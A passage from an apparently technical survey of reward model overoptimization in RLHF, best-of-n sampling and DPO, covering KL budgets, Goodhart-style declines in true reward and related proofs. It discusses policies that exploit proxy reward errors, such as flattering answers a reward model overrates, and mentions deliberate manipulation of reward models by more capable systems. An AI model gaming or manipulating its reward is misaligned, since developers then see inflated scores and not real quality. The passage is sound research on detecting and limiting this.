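This kind of noise cannot make the true reward fall, so something else must explain b. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this reading, b falls as reward models get larger because larger models are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

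Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but length doesn't make them informative. The resulting curves would look much like those from regressional Goodhart. The researchers didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model, because their models weren't capable enough. They warned that the fitted laws may break down for models capable of such manipulation.

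This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The noise argument assumes that the noise is normal or tightly bounded, and the researchers note that other kinds of noise might also produce a fall. For reinforcement learning, the split between a and b also depends partly on the unit used for KL divergence. Measuring it in bits would make a the gold reward at one bit and change the ratio of a to b, even though the reward model would be the same.

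### Retraining the reward model along the way

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much this could help. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances measured in d add up from one round to the next. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

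$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds b d log k to the gold reward. In the earlier illustration, covering the distance to the 20-nat peak in four rounds would add 1.24, raising the gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14. The term containing a doesn't change, so on the researchers' interpretation retraining doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart.

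Gao and colleagues say the estimate can't hold for large k, because the gold reward would then grow without limit. The estimate also depends on the curve at short distances, where the formula is least reliable.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, though most of the improvement came within the first three rounds. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the base policy each round. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy had difficulty recovering from overoptimization. When they simply used the latest policy as the starting point,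 the average gold score stayed at or below zero throughout the third and fourth rounds.

These results support retraining but don't confirm the formula. The estimate assumes a chain of short steps with an equally good reward model at each one. The recipe that worked best had no chain, because it reset the policy to its starting point each time, and its gains came from reward models that got better. The chained runs went well past the peak in their first round, which the estimate assumes they don't.

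### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the formula for the tilted policy. Solved for the reward, the formula gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Developers can therefore replace the reward with the log-ratio and train the policy directly on people's comparisons, with the policy in effect serving as its own reward model.

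In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct alignment methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse as they moved further from the base policy.

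Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump on a square-root scale but don't show which formula is right. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because a win rate cannot go below zero.

Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the base policy under the same settings and overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Size probably mattered less in 2022 because Gao and colleagues could enlarge the policy without changing the reward model. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

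Length explains part of the problem, as smaller models relied on it more. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as KL grew.

### When the curve is not an inverted U

True reward often rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, but not always. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out four ways it can change when a system selects among responses from the base policy: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"), or decline from the start.

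For best-of-n, the shape depends entirely on how good the responses are at each proxy rank u. If r(u) is the average true reward at that rank, then best-of-n gives

$$R(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As n grows, the weight moves toward the highest ranks. In the long run, what matters is whether true reward is rising or falling among the responses that the proxy likes most. The start is different, because going from one sample to two affects the whole range. There, true reward rises if it correlates positively with the logarithm of the rank across all the base policy's responses. (Khalaf and colleagues instead use the slope of r at the very lowest ranks, which doesn't determine what happens to a system that starts from n = 1.)

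| Correlation of true reward with log rank | True reward toward the top ranks | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Positive | Falling | Rise, then fall |
| Negative | Rising | Fall, then rise |
| Negative | Falling | Immediate decline |

The table holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point, however it varies with rank. This is too strong, because their proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. For example, if a response has a true reward of 1 when its proxy rank is between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.95 and 0.97, and 0 otherwise, the average true reward is 0.22 at n = 1, falls to 0.11 at n = 6, rises to 0.19 at n = 25 and then falls toward zero. A developer who sees true reward start to fall therefore can't be certain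 that it won't recover, or that a recovery will last.

Khalaf and colleagues looked for these shapes in data from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 study that had adopted the gold-model design. The data contained 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and for some proxies they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. They could find the best n when true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to use the base policy unchanged. Their method needs a sample of true-reward scores to locate the peak, because proxy scores and KL divergence are not enough.

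Training can also lower true reward from the start. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether AI models can move through a scene to reach a given viewpoint. The starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 15.0% with a stronger KL penalty and 9.4% with a weaker one. These figures compare penalty strengths, not measured KL divergences, but neither setting shows success rising before it falls.

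*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that looser KL constraints mostly helped. The researchers trained models to write stories with an online version of DPO, in which a language model judges pairs of fresh stories during training. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Reddit votes served as the gold evaluator, and they used its judgments to give each policy an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Loosening the constraint by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, while the KL divergence at the peak rose from 0.061 to 0.887. The researchers warn that they smoothed these KL values and that the results don't establish a safe threshold. The rating may peak at a still higher KL.

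Longer training did lower the ratings in other runs of the same study. With judges that wrote out their reasoning first, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training. A policy with a high gold rating could also have a serious fault. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a response by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. A verifier can still make mistakes, such as accepting incorrect code that passes all the visible tests.

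With a yes-or-no reward, the tilted policy can't overoptimize in the usual way. It multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the proportion of accepted responses that are correct stays the same. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of the base policy's responses to a prompt, including all the correct ones, and three quarters of the accepted responses are correct. As β falls, true accuracy rises from 30% toward 75% without ever declining. The KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, and the curve flattens as it nears that limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the limiting policy as the base model restricted to valid answers, which the tilted policy approaches but never reaches while β is above zero.

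Actual training can leave this path, because changing a network's parameters for one prompt also changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect on a network so small that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network was trained on 64 prompts, each a multiplication of two single-digit numbers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. The base model was right 44% of the time, and on average about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. If training only filtered the responses, true accuracy would level off at about 87%.

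When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, training reached 97% accuracy. The network learned to avoid a given wrong answer on prompts where the verifier rejected it, and this carried over to other prompts. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for every prompt, accuracy reached only 84% and varied widely between runs.

The learning rate also mattered. When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, training at a learning rate of 0.01 increased those wrong answers' share of the accepted responses in all ten runs. True accuracy fell to 27.5%, well below the base model's.

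A model's KL divergence from its base policy is also a poor predictor of how accurate it will be compared with other models. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) covers several models trained on grade-school math problems. The most accurate one had a relatively low KL divergence. A 7-billion-parameter model moved further and earned the highest reward, but it was less accurate. Each of these models has its own base policy, so their KL figures measure distances from different starting points.

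## Why do gains grow with the square root of KL, and how large a budget can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found their two curves by trying out formulas, and both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. A short proof explains the square root by showing that K nats of KL divergence can raise the average reward by at most an amount proportional to √K, whatever the optimization method.

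### A ceiling on the gain

The proof starts from the objective for KL-penalized training, J(π), which equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the tilted policy. Since a KL divergence is never negative, J(π) cannot exceed β log Z. The constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses. Writing K for the KL divergence of π from the base policy and rearranging gives the entropy inequality, which holds for every policy and every positive β:

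$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \beta K + \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The last term depends only on how the base policy's responses score. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(μ/β + s²/2β²), so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \beta K + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

Because this holds for every β, we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is s/√(2K), where the two terms are equal, and it gives

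$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le s\sqrt{2K}$$

The same ceiling applies to proxy reward and true reward, as long as s is the spread of the reward in question under the base policy.

The proof also works for scores that aren't exactly normal, as long as the average of exp(r/β) is no larger than it would be for a normal distribution with the same mean and a spread of s. Statisticians call such scores sub-Gaussian. The s that satisfies this condition can be much larger than the standard deviation. The toy chatbot's scores have a standard deviation of 0.34. Using that as s would put the ceiling at 0.74 for 2.3 nats, but training raised the average score by 1.29. This happened because the flattering answers, which make up 1% of the base policy's output, score 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are confined to a range of width W, setting s to W/2 always works. The toy chatbot's scores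 have a range of 2, so this puts the ceiling at 2.1.

### Reaching the ceiling

When the scores are exactly normal, the tilted policy reaches the ceiling. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by s²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so K = s²/(2β²). Solving for β and substituting gives a gain of s√(2K).

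Best-of-n sampling comes close. In the table, the gains are in multiples of s.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | Ceiling on the gain | Average gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

The first nat raises the ceiling on the gain in average reward by 1.41 s, while the tenth raises it by only 0.23 s. Doubling the ceiling takes four times as many nats. Its slope at K nats is s/√(2K), which equals the β of the tilted policy at that point, as expected since β is the penalty per nat.

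### The geometric argument and the general bound

Two years before anyone applied this proof to language models, Bai and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They explained this geometrically. When the policy changes slightly, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in direct proportion to it, because nobody has yet optimized the starting policy for reward and so it is unlikely to sit at a peak. Reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

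They concluded that most of their training stayed in the region where this approximation holds. That may be true, but a straight line is weak evidence for it, because with normally distributed scores the tilted policy stays on the line at any KL divergence. A divergence of 10 nats is also hardly small, since it equals the divergence from keeping only one response in 22,000.

Bai and colleagues also found that the lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel when the same reward model trained and evaluated them. If that held generally, you could forecast a large model's final reward from its starting score and a training run on a small model. The ceiling's slope is s√2, so parallel lines suggest that scores vary about equally in models of different sizes, provided that training uses nats equally efficiently in each.

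They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a bound for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the base policy. For best-of-n, the usual KL formula can be used for K. Earlier work often assumed bounded rewards, but most reward models can output any number, so a condition on the tails is more realistic.

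Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling. Only a base policy whose scores have a fatter upper tail can raise it. For one class of such distributions, the ceiling becomes s√(2K) + cK, where c measures how much fatter the tail is. A base policy that occasionally writes an outstanding answer therefore leaves more room for improvement. With a proxy reward, however, the extra room may come from answers that the reward model badly overrates.

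### What a decline requires

The ceiling never comes down as K grows, so on its own it cannot explain why true reward falls. As Gao and colleagues showed, Gaussian noise in the proxy doesn't explain it either. If the proxy reward and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation c, tilting toward the proxy raises the true reward by

$$c\,s_V\sqrt{2K}$$

where s_V is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. When noise contributes half of the proxy's variance, c is 0.71, and 10 nats raise the true reward by 3.2 of its standard deviations instead of 4.5. Each further nat adds less, but the true reward has no peak.

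The conclusion holds well beyond the normal distribution. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward V plus an independent error X. The tilted policy multiplies probabilities by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the distribution of V changes exactly as if the policy had been tilted toward true reward alone. Some of the KL divergence comes from favoring higher X, which doesn't raise V, but lowering β never lowers the average of V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a similar result: if the error is independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.

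But the improvement can be extremely slow. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyzes best-of-n with independent Gaussian errors when the true reward has a maximum. The top proxy score grows only in proportion to √(log n). When the error has a standard deviation of 1, raising the top score by one point at n = 60,000 takes roughly a hundred times as many samples. If rewards vary continuously up to the maximum, the gap between the true reward and that maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n). At that rate, halving the gap left at 100 samples would take 100 million samples.

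When errors are light-tailed, the tilted policy's true reward can decline only if the error depends on the true reward. The open reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* appeared to be light-tailed, so the paper proposes this dependence as the likely explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues saw. The dependence can be subtle. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, and is exact otherwise. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased.

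If we keep only responses above a proxy threshold and raise the threshold, the average true reward climbs to about 0.74 at 1 nat and then falls to about 0.32 at 4 nats. Past a certain point, nearly all the top scores belong to mediocre responses with lucky noise. (The paper gives the eventual limit as zero, but it is 1, because the threshold also favors the better responses among the mediocre ones. The average approaches that limit very slowly.)

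*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

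$$n^{\star} = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

where g is the gap between the two means divided by the gap between the two standard deviations.

For example, suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 samples if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula gives only the rough scale of the turning point and leaves out how common correct answers are. Still, a safe budget can be very sensitive to a modest difference in spread, which a developer could easily miss in a small validation set.

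Mroueh's explanation for the decline assumes that the proxy overestimates true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence. The upper bound on the true gain is then a square-root term minus a linear one, much like the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. But Mroueh doesn't explain why the overestimate grows.

### How far the proxy's error can shift

Even when error and true reward depend on each other, K nats can change the average error only so much. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the bound for an error, proxy reward minus true reward, that always lies within a range of width W:

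$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\text{error}]\,\right| \le W\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}$$

The average of a quantity with range W can change by at most W times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(K/2), which proves that the average can change by at most W√(K/2). The entropy inequality gives the same ceiling, because a quantity with range W is sub-Gaussian with s = W/2.

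If the proxy reward rises by more than W√(K/2), the true reward must have risen too. This guarantee covers very little optimization. At 2 nats the bound equals W, which is already the most the average error could ever shift. Limiting the shift to a tenth of W requires a KL budget of 0.02 nats, about the amount used by filtering out the 2% of responses that contain curses.

The bound can also be far higher than the actual increase in error. In the toy chatbot, the reward model overrates flattering answers by 2 points and scores the others correctly. Best-of-10 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.90 nats from the base policy, so the bound on the increase in average error is 1.34, but the actual increase is 0.17.

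Wahi also shows that moving further from the base policy doesn't necessarily increase error. If the base policy gives three responses equal probability and the proxy overrates only the second, by one point, the average error is 0.33. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the base, and its average error is 0.15. A policy that gives them 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away, but its average error is 0.40. The bound limits how much the average error can rise at each distance, but it doesn't identify which policies raise it.

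If the error is sub-Gaussian with spread s_e, the entropy inequality gives a more useful limit of s_e√(2K) on how much the average error can rise. For a tilted policy with normally distributed proxy scores of spread s, the true reward rises by at least (s − s_e)√(2K), however the error and the true reward are related. As long as s_e is smaller than s, the policy stays better than its base at any KL divergence. But s_e has to account for the largest errors, and a sample from the base policy may not contain any of them.

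### A budget that grows with the data

More comparisons should make a reward model more accurate and so justify a larger KL budget. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much larger in a simplified model. Each possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a base policy that chooses without regard to reward. Whatever the developer does with the data, the gain in true reward is at most

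$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K is the ceiling derived above. The part with M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, because the rewards are independent, give no information about any others. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing well among the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, at most 2pM on average. Even if the comparisons revealed those rewards exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

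To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the researchers use all the comparisons to rank a set of about √(2M) responses completely, comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy takes a random group of about e^K relevant responses from the set and returns the highest-ranked one. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats, and its gain is about s√(2K) until the group includes every relevant response in the set. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the upper limit is at most about √2 times this gain when both the data and the budget are large. With noisy comparisons, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the gain grows at the same rate.

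The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is how well they carry over from one prompt to another, because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Each doubling of the data then justifies about 0.7 more nats, and each tenfold increase about 2.3. The budget's starting level depends on p, which nobody can measure directly. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 if p is 1 in 1,000.

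In this model, the proxy is the best estimate of each reward given the data, so on average the proxy reward of the chosen response equals its true reward. Using more nats than the data supports therefore makes the gain level off, but not fall. The fall in true reward seen in overoptimization must come from flaws that real reward models have and this ideal proxy lacks.

### Testing the data rule

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare responses written by a 4-billion-parameter chatbot. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, with 300 per prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the same chatbot. They recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about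 8 nats. They repeated the test with tilted policies by reweighting the same responses.

The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak gold reward in some of these tests. Each entry is R², the share of the variation in peak reward that the formula accounts for. In the noisy tests, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
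|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M) on exact labels and slightly better on noisy ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. With the two larger proxies and exact labels, the tests favored √(log M). The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range of data, and √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over that interval.

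The good fit only partly supports the theory. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison. Under the theory's assumptions, such data would show only which of two responses was better, so the average gain could never exceed 0.56 s, however large M became. The new prompts also came with new responses, and under the theory the comparisons would carry no information about those. The growth with M must therefore come from reward models learning general features of good answers, which the theory represents only through the single number p.

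The assumption that scores are normally distributed may not matter much. The gold scores for all four prompts checked were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about budgets only indirectly. The experiment also used a reward model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. The researchers list human preferences and policy training among the next things to test. Until someone tests them, a developer with ten times as much data has some reason to allow 2 or 3 more nats in best-of-n sampling, but much less reason to add the same amount to a reinforcement learning run, which uses KL differently.

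## Does one nat mean the same under different optimization methods?

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in true reward or to overoptimize by the same amount. Gao and colleagues found both effects when they ran the two methods against the same proxy reward models, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, puts the difference at about tenfold. In the earlier example with invented coefficients, 10 nats is well past the best-of-n peak at 6.25 nats but only halfway to the reinforcement learning peak at 20. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends within any one method but "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between methods.

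### Steps and samples

Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

This fits the earlier point that KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift. If successive steps push the policy in roughly the same direction, the total shift is proportional to the number of steps, so the divergence is proportional to the square of that number. Steps in random directions would partly cancel out, so the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

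The table compares the two growth rates, supposing that training reaches 1 nat after 100 steps.

| Training steps, or samples per prompt | Reinforcement learning, in nats | Best-of-n, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.9 |

A training step and a sample take different amounts of work, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. The squared relationship is only approximate because PPO, the training method in these experiments, limits how far each update can move from a recent policy, which slows the growth.

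OpenAI warned that "not all nats are equal". It described best-of-n as the brute-force approach, which gets more from each nat when the KL budget is small but needs more computation when the budget is large. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, although its KL divergence from the base policy was at most 3.2 nats. OpenAI suspected that best-of-64 benefited from visiting many more websites, so this wasn't a clean test. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites later work in which best-of-n often had a higher win rate than KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

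*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) helps explain why best-of-n is so efficient. It proves that, in a simplified model of text, best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as responses get longer. The tilted policy achieves the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. With normally distributed scores, best-of-64 raises the average score by 2.34 standard deviations at 3.2 nats, while the tilted policy needs only 2.7 nats for the same gain. A trained network can achieve far less proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. If reinforcement learning needed ten times as many nats as best-of-64 for this gain, about 29 of its 32 nats would have added no proxy reward.

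### Where the extra nats go

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL divergence is a poor measure of optimization pressure across methods. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, so they add nats without raising either the proxy or the gold score. Other changes are small in nats but so well targeted that they alter behavior substantially.

A standard identity separates the useful nats from the irrelevant ones. Write π(r) for the distribution of proxy rewards under a policy, and π(y|r) for the distribution of its responses among those with proxy reward r. Then

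$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(r)\,\|\,\pi_0(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|r)\,\|\,\pi_0(y|r)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is the sum of a term for the shift in scores and a term for changes in the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. Best-of-n and the tilted policy change a response's probability according to its score alone, so their second term is zero. Training a network also changes wording, layout and much else, and all of those changes count toward the second term.

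For example, suppose a chatbot opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores the two equally. If training makes every reply open with "Certainly", the divergence rises by 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats without changing the proxy reward. Keeping only the top 0.1% of the base policy's responses would add the same amount. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves a language model with a much narrower range of outputs, so drift of this kind probably accounts for some of the extra KL.

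The same number of nats can also correspond to different rewards under different versions of reinforcement learning. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests a method that spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of a response instead of giving it all at the end. This method achieved more reward than the ordinary one at almost every KL divergence. The ordinary run's divergence also rose past its final value, then fell as training converged. A single run can therefore pass through the same KL value twice with different rewards, so a rule that stops training at a fixed value may stop it too early.

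A policy can also move far from the base policy without being overoptimized. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a training method that penalizes tokens outside the range of data where the reward model is reliable. With this method, gold reward kept rising along with proxy reward, even at KL divergences where runs with an ordinary KL penalty were overoptimized.

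### Farther from the base, but less exposed to error

In the earlier three-response example from Wahi, a policy 0.280 nats from the base had a smaller average error than one 0.013 nats away. The example also shows that ranking methods by how far they can move a policy can give the wrong order of risk. Suppose method A can produce either the base policy or the farther policy, and method B can produce either the base policy or the nearer one. Method A can move about 21 times as far in KL, but its largest average error is 1/3 (the base policy's error), compared with 0.40 for method B. The true reward is zero for all three responses, so the example shows only how wrong the proxy can be and can't show how true reward declines.

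Wahi also proves that such a ranking is valid when one method can produce every policy that another can, because the first method's largest possible error is then at least as great as the second's. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one allows, so raising the budget cannot lower the largest possible error among all permitted policies. But an actual method reaches only some of the policies within its budget, and two methods may reach quite different ones.

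KL divergence is much more comparable across methods when it is used to measure forgetting, the loss of skills that a model had before training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. On a small image-recognition task, one curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both methods, with an R² of 0.96. For language models, R² was 0.71. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it kept the model closer to the base policy, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct answers that were closest to the base policy.

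So for a similar gain, reinforcement learning moves further from the base policy than best-of-n does, but less far than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These forgetting results use the opposite direction of KL divergence, which averages over the base policy's outputs, so the nats aren't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger divergence did not mean more forgetting. Still, a plausible reason for the contrast is that forgetting is itself a departure from the base policy, while the harm from optimizing a proxy depends on where the reward model is wrong.

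### Proxy reward as the axis

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another measure of optimization, because both methods directly increase it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence. That makes sense, because shifting probability among equally scored responses adds nats but doesn't change the proxy reward.

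The two curves still differ. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. When two policies have the same average proxy reward but different average gold rewards, their proxy scores are spread differently or their responses differ in gold reward at the same proxy score.

Proxy reward also has the practical drawback that its units are specific to each reward model. Wahi points out that rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it changes the gap between proxy and true reward, even though the ranking of responses stays the same. Without calibration, a two-point gain under one reward model therefore can't be compared with a two-point gain under another.

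### Equal scores or equal KL?

In a December 2022 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022) argued that training on human feedback seems no worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful. A commenter, davidad, objected that people tend to approve of answers that only sound well reasoned. In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned correlates with being coherent. davidad argued that filtering preserves this correlation but reinforcement learning breaks it.

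Buck argued that when the methods are compared at equal reward, one can't say which has the worse Goodhart problem without further assumptions about how scores relate to true value, and cited the similar proxy-gold curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that at equal proxy scores the trained policy is much further from the base in KL. davidad disputed this but later withdrew the comment. LawrenceC added that reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats from the base policy, which best-of-n would need about 10 trillion samples to match. LawrenceC also noted that best-of-n with that many samples wouldn't clearly be safe either.

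Erik Jenner argued that 30 nats of reinforcement learning could be worse than 30 nats of best-of-n. In his example, a proxy X and a true value Y are normally distributed and positively correlated. Picking the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 will probably also give a high Y. But training might raise X just as much by shifting its mean without changing Y. Jenner described the selection pressure on the proxy as equal in both cases.

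The proxy scores are equal, but the KL divergences differ. The table shows the example with a correlation of 0.7, along with a case in which training improves Y more than filtering does. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Method | Gain in X | Gain in Y | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 5.9 |
| Training that shifts only X | 3.24 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Training that shifts X and Y | 3.24 | 4.54 | 10.3 |

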